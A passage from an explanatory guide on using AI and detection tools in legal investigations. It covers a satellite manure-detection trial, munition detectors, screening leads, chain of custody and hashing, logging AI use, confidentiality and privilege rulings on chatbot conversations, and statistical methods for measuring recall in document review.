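| Sent to the agency | 533 | 100% |
| Followed up by a specialist | 123 | 23% |
| Confirmed as manure | 64 | 12% |
| Found to violate the rules | 11 | 2% |

Of the 64 confirmed cases in which the detector found manure, 53 were not violations. In 27 of these cases, farmers said they had spread the manure before February 1, when the ban begins, and older satellite images supported at least 18 of their accounts. Most of the others came from farms too small for the ban to apply. One specialist found solid manure in a field and knew that the only large farm in the area produced liquid manure, which suggested that the solid manure came from a smaller farm. Satellite images don't show the size of a farm's herd, and the model's confidence scores were similar for lawful and unlawful spreading.

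A 2% yield may still be worthwhile. Public complaints typically bring the agency only one or two winter violations a year, so 11 was a large increase. The agency's staff still doubted that the tool justified their effort unless it could tell lawful spreading from unlawful.

The trial also suggests that the human screen discarded some correct detections. An environmental group ran its own trial at the same time, in which 15 volunteers drove about 4,300 miles to look at detections from public roads. The volunteers followed up 24 detections that the agency had also received but had not followed up, and they found manure at 8. The agency's figures count every detection that its staff screened out as a false alarm, so the true share of detections with manure was probably higher than 12%.

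### Cluster bombs in conflict video

Mnemonic, an organization that archives footage of conflicts, holds more videos than its researchers can watch. VFRAME, a computer vision project, builds detectors that search such archives for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Real photographs of these munitions are scarce. *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (Harvey and LeBrun, 2023) describes how VFRAME made up for this shortage for the 9N235, a submunition widely documented in Ukraine. The team photographed a disarmed 9N235 about 200 times, built a 3D model from the photographs and generated over 10,000 artificial images with different light, dirt and damage. They also photographed 3D-printed replicas outdoors.

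In a test with 2,099 examples, the detector found 2,076, missed 23 and raised 63 false alarms. Its F1 score was 98%, well above the best overall scores in the LegalLens studies, partly because a metal cylinder with six fins is easier to recognize than a breach of law. But only 44 of the examples came from social media, and more than 600 images or video frames showed only replicas. Harvey and LeBrun warn that the score depends entirely on a test set that outsiders cannot inspect.

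Results from the archive are less precise. Ars Electronica's *VFRAME* reports that a 2022 pilot with a detector for another weapon, the RBK-250 bomb, found over 1,000 videos of it among more than 3 million from Syria. Meedan, an organization that works with both groups, gives a similar figure. Neither source says how many of these videos a person confirmed. The British foundation Nesta wrote of the project's experiments that experts still had to verify the flagged videos and that the detector's precision was "still unclear." Researchers at Mnemonic's Syrian Archive also mark the munitions in relevant frames, and according to Nesta these marks are added to the training data.

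The missing number matters because so few videos in the archive show the bomb. If 1,000 of 3 million videos show it and the detector finds them all, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% would add about 3,000 videos that don't show it, and three of every four flags would be false. Experts could still review that many videos, but publishing the number of flags as a count of attacks would be a serious error.

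A confirmed video proves that the weapon was there, but investigators still have to establish where and when it was filmed, who fired the weapon and which law applied. Harvey and LeBrun note that neither Russia nor Ukraine had joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, although both must obey the rule against indiscriminate attacks. The Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of human rights lawyers, faces the same problem in Yemen, where Mnemonic has been developing similar detectors. GLAN's *YEMEN Airstrike* describes a database that links each piece of evidence to its source and to a particular airstrike, so items can support or contradict one another.

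### Screening a lead

The lawyer in the drug case should start with the original post, because a model's summary can leave out the sentence that makes the post harmless. The lawyer reads the whole discussion, checks the date and the account, and saves a copy in case the writer deletes the post. What sounds like a patient describing their own experience may be a joke or a quotation from a news story about another drug.

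The next step is to compare the post about the sales rep with the elements, the facts that a plaintiff must prove under a particular law. Private parties can't sue to enforce the federal drug advertising rules, so the firm would probably rely on something like a state consumer protection law. These laws differ, but the comparison might look like this.

| Element | What the post offers | What the lawyer still needs |
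|---|---|---|
| Someone misled the patient or left out an important fact | The rep "never mentioned liver damage" | The advertisement or sales script, and the warnings on the package |
| The drug maker was responsible | "The sales rep" | Proof that the rep worked for this company |
| The omission affected a decision | Nothing | Accounts from the patient and the doctor |
| The patient suffered a loss | Nothing definite | Medical records and receipts |

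If the lawyer can't find support for an element, the lead stays unconfirmed, no matter how many people repeat the story. In Wisconsin, the leads that failed at this stage described real events in which nobody had broken the law.

A lawyer hoping for a case may stop looking once the facts seem to support one, so the procedure should require a search for an innocent explanation. For example, the patient may have received a printed warning, or something else may have caused the liver damage. Any such explanation also needs to be checked, as the researchers checked the farmers' dates against old satellite images.

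Patterns across large datasets need particular care. In *How Legal Intelligence Is Transforming Case Discovery and Risk Management*, Berman and Rottman Frand (2025), the second of whom is a Darrow vice-president, suggest mapping herbicide use against cancer diagnoses in nearby towns. They write that AI can then use wind, water and medical data to establish legal causation. Such a map could be a good reason to hire an epidemiologist, but it can't by itself rule out that people in the towns are older, smoke more or get tested more often than people elsewhere. A simpler error can occur in the article's other example, retirement funds that underperform. Funds often change their names, so software may compare one fund's fees with another fund's returns.

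Corroboration has to come from something the detector didn't use. Ten copies of a post are one source, and a second model's agreement adds little if it read the same words. A witness's confirmation also adds little if police ask the witness to confirm a face that facial recognition software picked. Undark's *In Wisconsin, Satellites Spotlight Illegal Manure Spreading* (2024) describes much stronger corroboration from a farmer's own memory. A satellite had photographed about 56 tons of bedding and manure on a frozen field, and when the agency contacted the farmer, he remembered the spreading and realized that he had made a mistake.

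For the drug firm, useful support might come from a recording of its advertisement or from a former sales representative. Patients who respond to advertisements seeking plaintiffs are weaker support for the pattern, although each may have a valid claim. Kauflin reports that Darrow uses targeted advertising to find plaintiffs. An advertisement that describes the alleged harm attracts people who think they have suffered it, and it may also influence what they remember.

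The lawyer records every rejected lead, with the source, the date, the reason and who decided. "Rejected" and "could not tell" should be separate entries. The volunteers in Wisconsin made this distinction in a log published as *land-app-trial / elpc_responses_clean.csv*. One wrote "Cannot determine" for a field behind a hill and trees, which is more honest than reporting no manure. With this record, a second lawyer can reread a sample of the rejected leads without seeing the first decision and estimate how many real violations the screening missed. The firm can also return to a weak lead when a similar complaint arrives from another state.

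### The inquiry before a complaint

US lawyers already have to do much of this work before filing. Under Rule 11(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidentiary support, to the best of their knowledge after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. A lawyer may also include a claim that will likely have support after further investigation or discovery, but must specifically identify it as such.

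The firm in the drug case would need that allowance for allegations about what happened inside the company. It may have patients' statements and a recorded advertisement, but it can't see the sales script until discovery. It can allege that the script left out liver damage, mark the allegation as one that needs discovery, and explain why it is likely, for example because patients in several states heard the same wording. Under the official notes to the 1993 version of the rule, a lawyer must still investigate first and may not make claims without any factual basis.

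What is reasonable depends on the situation. The notes to the 1983 version mention how much time the lawyer had and whether they had to rely on the client for the facts or on another lawyer who referred the case. A quick inquiry may be justified when a patient's right to sue expires the next day, but a firm that has spent months running a detector can't cite lack of time.

A detector's flag is a poor basis for the certificate because, in the base-rate example, a lead is more likely false than true even after the second screen. A memo from a case-finding company is better if it attaches the sources, because the lawyer can open them. The lawyer still needs to read the evidence, even if the company says its analysts checked everything. The evidence has to exist and concern the defendant named in the complaint, but it doesn't have to be complete or in a form that a trial court would admit.

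Rule 11 doesn't govern a regulator's decision to investigate. The Wisconsin agency could call a farmer based on a dark patch alone, since a call isn't a public accusation. This is a sensible use of weak leads, as long as staff use the call to ask what happened and record the answer.

### Violations that nobody posts about

Screening can remove false leads but can't recover violations that never reached the detector. Online complaints come from people who know something went wrong, blame a company for it and feel safe enough to say so in public. A warehouse worker who depends on an employer for a visa may say nothing about unpaid overtime. A patient with liver damage may blame alcohol or age. Victims of price fixing usually don't know they paid too much.

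The training data can widen these gaps. In the 2024 competition, only 21 of the 473 labeled examples for matching concerned wages, against 234 on privacy. Hagag and colleagues report that several teams did badly on wage cases, and suggest that this was because the dataset was small and people describe such violations indirectly. The LegalLens data also came from US class actions and legal news in English, so a detector trained on it will tend to recognize the kinds of harm that American lawyers have already sued over.

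Commercial considerations also influence which leads firms pursue. Darrow's platform shows the size of each class, the projected fees and the defendant's annual revenue, as a guide to its ability to pay. LawNext's reporter asked the company's chief executive, Evya Ben Artzi, whether this would lead firms to ignore small claims, such as one worker's unpaid wages. Ben Artzi replied that truly individual violations are declining as companies apply their policies more systematically. Even if that is right, a firm paid from a share of the winnings has little financial reason to represent ten workers at a restaurant with no money.

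Other sources can cover some of the people who don't post. Justpoint, another company in Kauflin's article, searches millions of medical records for little-known drug side effects and may find harm that patients haven't connected with a drug. The satellite detector found manure that no neighbor had reported and that farms had left out of their own reports. Chugg and colleagues took a random sample of more than 30 spreading events and found public reports from the farm for only 13. In four of those cases, the reports mentioned the event.

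These sources also have gaps. The satellite trial mostly searched the land around large farms that already had permits, and its model could detect manure only against snow. The trial could therefore miss farms that had never applied for a permit, or manure on a field after a thaw.

A firm can estimate some of what its detector misses by checking items that the software didn't flag. Chugg and colleagues sampled 120 images with no detection, alongside their samples from the three confidence bands, and found new spreading events in 4% of them. They then multiplied the share of real events in each group by the size of the group and added the results:

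estimated total = Σ (real events in sample / sample size) × size of group

This gave about 951 events around 330 farms in two months, with a 68% confidence interval of 700 to 1,203. Counting only the detections would have missed every event in the group with no detections.

The drug firm could do the same with a few hundred unflagged posts. The estimate would cover patients who wrote something the detector missed, but not those who never wrote anything. To find the second group, someone would have to ask at clinics and pharmacies, or in languages the detector can't process.

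## Collecting, preserving and protecting the material

A saved copy of the post about liver damage helps the firm only if the firm can show that the copy matches what the patient put online. By then the patient may have deleted the account, and the drug maker's lawyers may suggest that someone at the firm, or an AI tool, changed the text. To answer them, the firm needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the copy and what they did with it from the time it was captured until it is presented in court.

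### From capture to storage

The reference standard for online material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), a manual that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published with the University of California, Berkeley. It concerns war crimes and human rights violations, but its steps suit any case built on public posts. Fortuna's *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

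To collect the post, a paralegal saves the web address, the page's source code, an image of the full page, the replies, the account profile and, as separate files, any attached photos or videos. The paralegal then notes who made the capture, on which machine and when. This is close to the Protocol's own list, and a screenshot alone would leave out most of it.

Metadata is easy to lose. Many platforms strip camera data from uploaded photos, so the firm should ask the patient for the original file from the phone. At the drug maker, opening a file or dragging it to another folder can change its recorded dates, so the technician should use forensic copying software.

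According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court requires metadata that includes a chronological chain of custody, the identity of the source, and the original author and recipient. Nobody can reliably reconstruct these facts years later. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* (2020 advance version) warns that a court cannot treat information as reliable if investigators collected or preserved it by unsound methods.

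The firm stores the original where nobody can overwrite it and keeps a second copy elsewhere. All later work, including any by an AI tool, uses working copies. If a tool damages a file or converts it to another format, the firm can make a new copy and repeat the step.

### What a hash proves

Right after the capture, the paralegal computes a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character string that starts with 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". If the stored video still has its original hash three years later, the firm can be confident that the file has not changed.

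The chance that an altered file would match the original's 256-bit hash by accident is negligible, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. But researchers have deliberately produced different files with the same hash under two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so the record should name the function used. If someone later finds a weakness in that function, the firm can hash the originals again with a newer one.

A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the paralegal computed the hash, so a fake video can have one too. The hash doesn't identify the author or show that the content is true, and it proves a date only if someone independent recorded the hash at the time. The firm should keep the hashes apart from the files, ideally with an outside time-stamping service, because someone with access to both could replace them without leaving a trace.

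Hashes can differ even when nobody has tampered with the evidence. Saving a photo in another format changes its hash even if the picture looks identical, and two captures of the same web page may have different hashes because the page loaded a different advertisement. The custody record has to include the reason for any such difference.

### A log of every AI operation

The Protocol's advance version appeared two years before ChatGPT, so investigators have to extend its documentation rules to language models. A recent US ruling gives them good reason to do so.

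The Conservation Law Foundation is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. An assistant to its expert witness, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o to filter documents for her, and Oreskes testified that AI had served as a "sieve". In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first federal decision of its kind. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports the foundation's objection that the order demanded material that did not exist.

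A district judge upheld the order in November. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he held that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of the basis for the expert's opinions, so a party must disclose them with the expert's report. The foundation has until December 18 to comply, but nobody kept a complete record. Without one, neither Shell nor the expert can show whether the filter dropped documents that contradict the expert's opinions.

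The following invented entry shows what the firm in the drug case might record when a model drafts one line of the chronology.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 0412, November 9, 2026, 14:32 UTC |
| Operator | J. Ortiz, paralegal |
| Input | Working copy of email DM-0048213, with its full SHA-256 hash |
| Task | Draft a one-sentence chronology entry |
| Model | Provider, model name and exact version number, used through the firm's business account |
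| Settings | Web search off, chat memory off |
| Instructions | File chronology_v7, saved in full with its hash |
| Output | "Manager orders removal of liver warning from sales script" |
| Human decision | Rejected by M. Chen on November 10. The email asks whether the script should mention liver damage. Corrected by hand. |

The log entry for an AI output needs to include the model's exact version, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. It also needs to include the output itself, because running the same instructions again may produce different words. For a review of 100,000 documents, one entry can cover the whole batch if it lists the files with their hashes and labels.

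The log may itself become evidence. Courts generally treat prompts and outputs like any other electronic records, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). It advises parties to preserve the relevant ones, along with the account settings, once they have a duty to preserve evidence. It also warns that relying on an AI output in a filing may expose the prompts behind it. Lawyers should therefore limit the log to what the software did and who checked it, and keep their views on the strength of the case in separate notes.

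### When the collected material is synthetic

Even a careful chain of custody won't reveal that material was forged before it was collected. A competitor could post a hundred invented complaints about the drug, and someone hoping for a payment could generate a fake recording of a sales representative. The LegalLens annotators had trouble spotting GPT-4's imitations, which suggests that careful reading won't reliably expose such forgeries.

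Some detection tools are classifiers, which score an item by looking for statistical patterns that AI generators leave in images, sound or text. Watermark detectors look for a hidden signal that some companies build into their generators' output, so a match is fairly strong evidence that a particular generator made the item. Signed provenance records, such as Content Credentials, list the device or program that made a file and the later edits. A missing watermark or signed record means little, because many generators add neither and uploading a file may remove the record.

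Published error rates for deepfake detectors depend heavily on the test material. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark published in 2025, consists of real and fake media that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, open-source detectors scored 50% lower on its video, 48% lower on its audio and 45% lower on its images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. These results show that laboratory scores can overstate accuracy, but generators and detectors have both changed since then, so the figures shouldn't be used as error rates for tools on sale today. A firm should ask the seller how often the tool misses fakes and raises false alarms on recent files of the same kind as the evidence, compressed in the same way.

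Even a fairly accurate detector leaves much to check. If 20 of 1,000 collected videos are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos will flag 18 fakes and 49 real videos, so almost three in four flags will be wrong. The two fakes it misses may be the most dangerous, because a determined forger can keep making new versions until one passes.

The source and context therefore deserve more weight than a detector's score. An investigator looks for the earliest upload, contacts the person who filmed the event and asks for the original file. Buildings, shadows and weather can confirm or contradict the claimed place and time, and footage shot by a stranger from another angle is even better evidence. In the drug case, a pharmacy record can show whether the patient ever received the drug.

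These checks also catch genuine videos with false captions, a common deception that no detector can reveal. Footage of a 2016 bombing contains no synthetic content, but it is false evidence of a bombing in 2026. The Protocol defines verification as analysing the source, the content and the technical properties of the file, and a detector helps only with the last.

Context checks can also fail, because a forger can consult the same maps as the investigator, and one person may control several accounts that seem to confirm one another. If the source is unknown and nothing independent supports the item, the investigator should record it as unverified, whatever the detector's score. Evidence about the source also protects genuine footage against a defendant's claim that it is AI-generated, which courts assess under the rules on authentication.

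### What happens to case material in an AI service

When the firm asks a language model to summarize an email, the text usually goes to a provider's servers. The provider may store it with the answer, let staff read it to investigate misuse, pass it to subcontractors or train later models on it. The contract and account settings determine which of these it can do. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) advises companies to check the terms on training, retention, deletion, human review, subcontractors and access, and whether the provider will notify them if a government or someone else demands their data.

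The firm has to be especially careful with the drug maker's documents. Parties often receive confidential documents under a protective order, a court order that restricts what they may do with them. The magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), an employment case in Colorado, added an AI clause to such an order. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* calls it the most detailed framework of its kind. Under the clause, a party may give confidential information to an AI service only if the contract:

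- forbids the provider to store or use inputs to train or improve its model;
- forbids disclosure to third parties unless it is essential to delivering the service, and holds those third parties to equally protective terms;
- lets the party remove or delete all the confidential information on request.

The party must also keep written proof of these terms. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that the clause rules out most free and cheap tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage, and asked how they would keep up as large firms buy better AI.

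Keeping the files on a local computer doesn't necessarily avoid these rules. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark suit by Airbnb against Alan Tillman, who represented himself. The protective order required a party to certify safeguards in writing before submitting confidential material to an AI tool. Tillman had given Codex, an OpenAI agent that worked on his computer, access to a folder that held all of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. On December 2, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access amounted to submitting the files.

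The judge barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay the company's expenses for the sanctions motion, but she declined to ban AI from the whole case or strike his AI-assisted filings. Tillman had admitted that he could delete his own folder but could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked. Few law firms could certify that from their own knowledge either, so they need the provider's written commitment before they start.

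A court can order an AI provider to keep data it has promised to delete. Katten reports that in May 2025 a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a district judge upheld orders that OpenAI produce a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. It is therefore safer for a lawyer never to send a patient's name to the service than to rely on a deletion clause.

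Users can cause leaks without any failure by the provider. Mondaq's *The Claude Transcript Problem* (2026) reports that conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, appeared in Google searches in July 2026 after users created public links to them. In one, a lawyer asked whether attorneys in Kansas must report their own suspected ethical violations. Firms can prevent this error by switching off link sharing for the whole account. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) covers confidentiality, client consent and supervision in the use of generative AI. According to Mondaq, however, no ethics opinion has addressed whether creating such a link gives up privilege.

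### Whether exchanges with a chatbot are privileged

A patient in the drug case may have asked a chatbot whether to sue before calling the firm. Whether the drug maker can demand that conversation depends on two separate protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of a lawsuit and is harder to lose.

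In the best-known ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) denied both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection to 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner had used the chatbot to work out his defense after learning that he was a target of the investigation, and later gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Rakoff found no attorney-client privilege because Claude isn't a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on the conversations and disclose them to others, including authorities. Heppner's lawyers also hadn't told him to use Claude, and sending them the documents afterward didn't make the documents privileged.

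Rakoff denied work-product protection because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time. He added that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, the chatbot might arguably have functioned like an expert who assists the lawyer within the privilege.

Four civil rulings in 2026 went the other way on work product.

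| Case | Who used the chatbot | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court, Michigan, February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The defendants could not obtain her AI materials |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court, Colorado, March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work-product protection applied, but he had to name any tool he had used on confidential material |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June | The non-lawyer head of a company that had lawyers | Most of the chats were protected, but the company had to disclose the discovery material it had shared |
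| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June | A defendant without a lawyer | The plaintiffs could not get the chats from OpenAI by subpoena |

The main disagreement is over whose work the doctrine protects. Rakoff saw its purpose as protecting lawyers' thinking. Dominguez Braswell relied on the text of the federal civil rule, which covers material prepared by a party. The Texas rule has similar wording, and the judge in *Tate* expressly disagreed with *Heppner*, according to National Law Review's *Texas Judge Suggests Non-Lawyer AI ‘Chats’ May Be Protected Attorney Work Product* (2026).

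The civil judges also held that using a chatbot doesn't waive work-product protection. Material loses that protection when it reaches an opponent or becomes much more likely to, and a chatbot isn't an opponent. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, called such programs "tools, not persons". This reasoning doesn't preserve attorney-client privilege, which a person can lose by sharing the privileged communication with any outsider.

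*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) overstates the agreement among the courts when it calls *Heppner* the lone outlier and says that all four civil decisions distinguish it. *Warner* doesn't mention *Heppner*. Patti issued it on the day that Rakoff ruled from the bench, a week before the written opinion. Patti also rejected the request as late and irrelevant, so the passage on work product was a fallback. Rakoff's reasoning isn't limited to criminal cases, because he expressly disagreed with an earlier civil ruling that had protected a party's own material.

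All five rulings come from trial courts and don't bind courts elsewhere. Until appeals courts decide the issue, the firm should tell each patient at the first meeting not to discuss the case with a chatbot. If a client's own research would help, a lawyer should request it in writing, choose the tool and check its terms. Gunderson Dettmer warns that a business account supports confidentiality but doesn't create privilege by itself.

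### Reviewing documents for privilege with AI

The drug maker's lawyers have to find the privileged documents among their client's files before they hand anything over. This is harder than finding the responsive ones, because responsiveness depends mostly on what an email is about, while privilege depends on who wrote it, in what role, for what purpose, and who else received it. "Please check the liver wording" may be privileged when a sales manager sends it to the company's lawyer, but not when the same manager sends it to an advertising agency. If the lawyer also runs a business unit, even the first email may be ordinary business correspondence, which isn't privileged.

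Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes one use of Relativity's aiR for Privilege, a tool based on language models, in an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents. Before the tool could start, a lawyer needed almost two weeks to determine whether each law firm, attorney and outside party in the documents was on the client's side. The tool then sorted the documents into categories and gave reasons for its predictions. The lawyer made little use of the reasons but found the categories very helpful for deciding what to check.

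The review cost about 75% less than the estimated price of having contract attorneys read everything. Arnold & Porter gives no error rate, so it is unclear whether the review was equally safe. By design, the tool marked too many documents as privileged so that it would miss few, which left people with many predictions to correct. The firm adds that the tool may not be worthwhile for very large collections, because Relativity charges per document, or for very small ones, because of the preparation required.

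Lawyers sampled the clear predictions and looked more closely at the categories in between, such as messages to an attorney with no apparent legal advice, or documents full of legal terms with no apparent attorney. In any review, lawyers should still decide whose presence breaks the privilege, whether mixed legal and business advice qualifies, whether the client has already given up the privilege, and whether a lawyer's advice furthered a crime, which removes the protection. The unsupervised agent in Sinha and colleagues' simulation made far too many mistakes for lawyers to let such a tool release documents by itself.

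Some privileged documents will get through review anyway. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that discloses one by accident keeps the privilege only if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. The drug maker could spend months arguing over whether its AI review was reasonable. Rule 502(d) lets a federal judge order in advance that disclosure connected with the case doesn't waive the privilege, and that order binds other federal and state courts too.

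If the order protects only "inadvertent" disclosures, the parties may end up arguing about carelessness again, so lawyers often ask for an order that applies regardless of the care taken. A private agreement without an order binds only the parties to it, and a foreign court may ignore even a good order. The order also does not release the drug maker's lawyers from their duty of confidentiality to their client, so it does not justify skipping the review.

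### Duties to the people in the data

The firm's collection contains health details about patients who never hired it, and the drug maker's mailboxes contain messages about employees' divorces and illnesses. If the case took place in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would require a lawful basis for each use of this data. A law firm would often rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the people concerned. Health data needs a further justification, which the GDPR provides when the data is necessary to bring or defend a legal claim. Police and prosecutors follow a separate EU directive.

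Consent is often a poor basis for keeping evidence because a person can withdraw it, and an employee may not feel free to refuse when their boss asks for it. People who posted in public haven't agreed to become part of a case file, and the GDPR still applies to the firm even when anyone can read the posts.

The GDPR also requires data minimization, which means using only the data needed for the purpose. Before the firm sends complaints to a language model, it can replace names and addresses with codes and keep the key on its own system. This reduces the harm from a leak, but it doesn't make the text anonymous, because a rare illness and the name of a small town may be enough to identify someone.

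The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, so protection comes from narrower statutes, protective orders and court rules. For example, Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to shorten Social Security numbers and reduce children's names to initials in court filings. People who sue also lose some control over their records. In *Warner*, the judge kept the plaintiff's AI materials private but ordered her to sign releases for records from two therapists and a doctor. The drug firm should warn its patients about this before they join the case.

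In a conflict, a leak can get a witness killed. The abstract of the United Nations' *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* describes measures to protect people's digital, physical and psychosocial safety. Protecting people can conflict with preserving evidence, since the location data that proves where someone filmed a strike may also lead to their home. Investigators should encrypt the original, restrict access to it and give analysts a working copy with the location data and faces removed. Messaging the person who filmed the video can also expose them if their phone is monitored.

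A witness who agrees to an interview needs to know who will see the statement, whether an AI service will process it, and that a court may order its disclosure. Investigators shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because in a criminal case they may have to give the statement to the defense.

### Evidence that helps the defense

Prosecutors have duties that the drug firm doesn't. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that they must disclose evidence that favors the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), it added that they must learn of favorable evidence known to the police and others working on the case. The International Criminal Court's statute goes further and requires its prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally.

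A filter tuned only to incriminating material makes these duties hard to fulfill. Suppose the police seize 200,000 messages, of which 300 incriminate the suspect and 40 support an alibi. They train a ranking model on examples of incriminating messages and read the top 5,000 results. These include 270 of the 300 incriminating messages, a recall of 90%, but only 6 of the 40 that support the alibi. A message such as "stuck at my sister's until nine" may rank low because it shares no words with the incriminating examples. The 90% figure covers only incriminating messages, so it does not reflect the 34 alibi messages left unread.

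The bias can carry into later steps. Investigators who have read mostly incriminating messages may write a one-sided chronology, and the prosecutor who decides on charges may see only that chronology. A language model may not correct them, since Pulvino and colleagues found a leaning toward charges. Data minimization can make the loss permanent if the police delete everything the filter rejected.

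The police should run a second search, with its own instructions, for evidence that helps the suspect. Someone other than the lead investigator writes down what would be true if the suspect were innocent, such as another location, another user of the phone or a lawful reason for the payments, and searches for evidence of each. Defense lawyers can suggest names and terms that the police wouldn't know. The team then draws a random sample from the messages that neither search selected, and a person reads it for evidence that helps the suspect. Such messages are rare, so a small sample may contain none even if dozens remain. The police should therefore keep the whole collection.

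Prosecutors can also give the defense everything. In the Enron case against Jeffrey Skilling, a federal appeals court accepted a disclosure of several hundred million pages, partly because the files were searchable and prosecutors had supplied indexes and a set of important documents. A public defender with no review software and only a few weeks before trial may be unable to use much of such a disclosure. Prosecutors who used AI to search the material should offer the defense the same search tools and the log of their searches.

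## Measuring what a document review missed

The drug maker's lawyers can't judge how much they missed by looking at what they found. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test in which experienced lawyers searched a real collection with keywords. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they had found about 20%. To get a reliable figure, someone has to look among the documents the review rejected.

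Ahmadia and colleagues, who recount this test, describe a procedure in which the lawyers first decide what result would let them stop. The lawyers then draw a random sample from the whole collection and have a qualified person code it without seeing the earlier labels. They calculate recall with a confidence interval, read the documents the review missed, fix the cause and test again. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. This connection matters more for the article's favorable remarks about generative AI review than for its arithmetic, which anyone can check.

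### Deciding beforehand when to stop

For the drug case, a one-page plan could state the recall and precision the lawyers are aiming for, the margin of error they will accept, the richness they expect, who will code the sample, and what result would require more work. Without a written plan, a lawyer who sees a recall of 62% a week before the deadline can more easily find reasons to accept it.

If the lawyers use TAR 2, they also need a rule for when to pause and take the sample, because the software keeps supplying documents until the collection runs out. They usually watch the yield, the share of responsive documents in each new batch. In July 2026 the parties to an antitrust case against health insurers and the company Zelis asked the court to adopt such a rule. Under the protocol attached to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026), a party can't stop until the last three or four batches,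 which must total at least 1,000 documents, contain no more than 10% to 15% responsive documents.

A falling yield can mean that few responsive documents remain, or that the model ranks the remaining ones too low. If the drug maker's staff used a code name for liver damage and no reviewer has yet labeled an email that uses it, the model may leave those emails at the bottom of the queue while the yield drops. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend sampling low-ranked documents during the review as well as at the end.

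### Calculating recall from a sample

In the article's example of 5% elusion, the review marked 100,000 of a million documents as responsive and discarded the other 900,000. Samples show that 55% of the marked documents and 5% of the discarded ones are responsive.

- Found = precision × documents marked responsive = 0.55 × 100,000 = 55,000
- Missed = elusion × discard set = 0.05 × 900,000 = 45,000
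- Recall = found / (found + missed) = 55,000 / 100,000 = 55%

A party that receives only an elusion figure should therefore ask for the precision and the size of both groups.

The lawyers can also draw one random sample from the whole collection, which Ahmadia and colleagues recommend for most cases. In another of their examples, people code 1,600 documents from a collection of a million and find 400 responsive ones. The review had marked 350 of those 400 as responsive, so its estimated recall is 87.5%.

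A different 1,600 documents would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of random samples. For a share p measured on n documents, the margin on either side of the estimate is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.875 and n = 400, the margin is about 3 points, so the interval runs from 84% to 91%. n is the number of responsive documents in the sample, because the other 1,200 documents don't help show what share of the responsive ones the review found.

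A single recall figure for the whole collection can hide poor recall in one part of it. In this example, people read 200,000 of the documents, ranking software handled 300,000 and a language model handled 500,000. If the responsive documents were spread evenly, about 80 of the 400 would be in the part that people read. If the reviewers found only 48 of those 80 (60%) and the two software methods found 302 of the other 320 (94%), overall recall would still be 87.5%.

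Stratified sampling can reveal such a gap. The lawyers divide the collection into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. The drug maker's lawyers might use separate strata for emails, chats and scanned letters. To get an overall figure, they scale each result up to the size of its stratum, as the researchers did with the satellite images of Wisconsin farms. Ahmadia and colleagues would reserve this method for cases where the strata probably differ, because it complicates the design and the analysis.

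### Why rare documents make recall expensive to measure

Rearranging the margin formula gives the number of responsive documents the sample must contain:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

A margin of 5 points requires about 385 responsive documents in the worst case, when recall is 50%, and about 246 when recall is near 80%. To find the total sample size, the lawyers divide these numbers by the richness.

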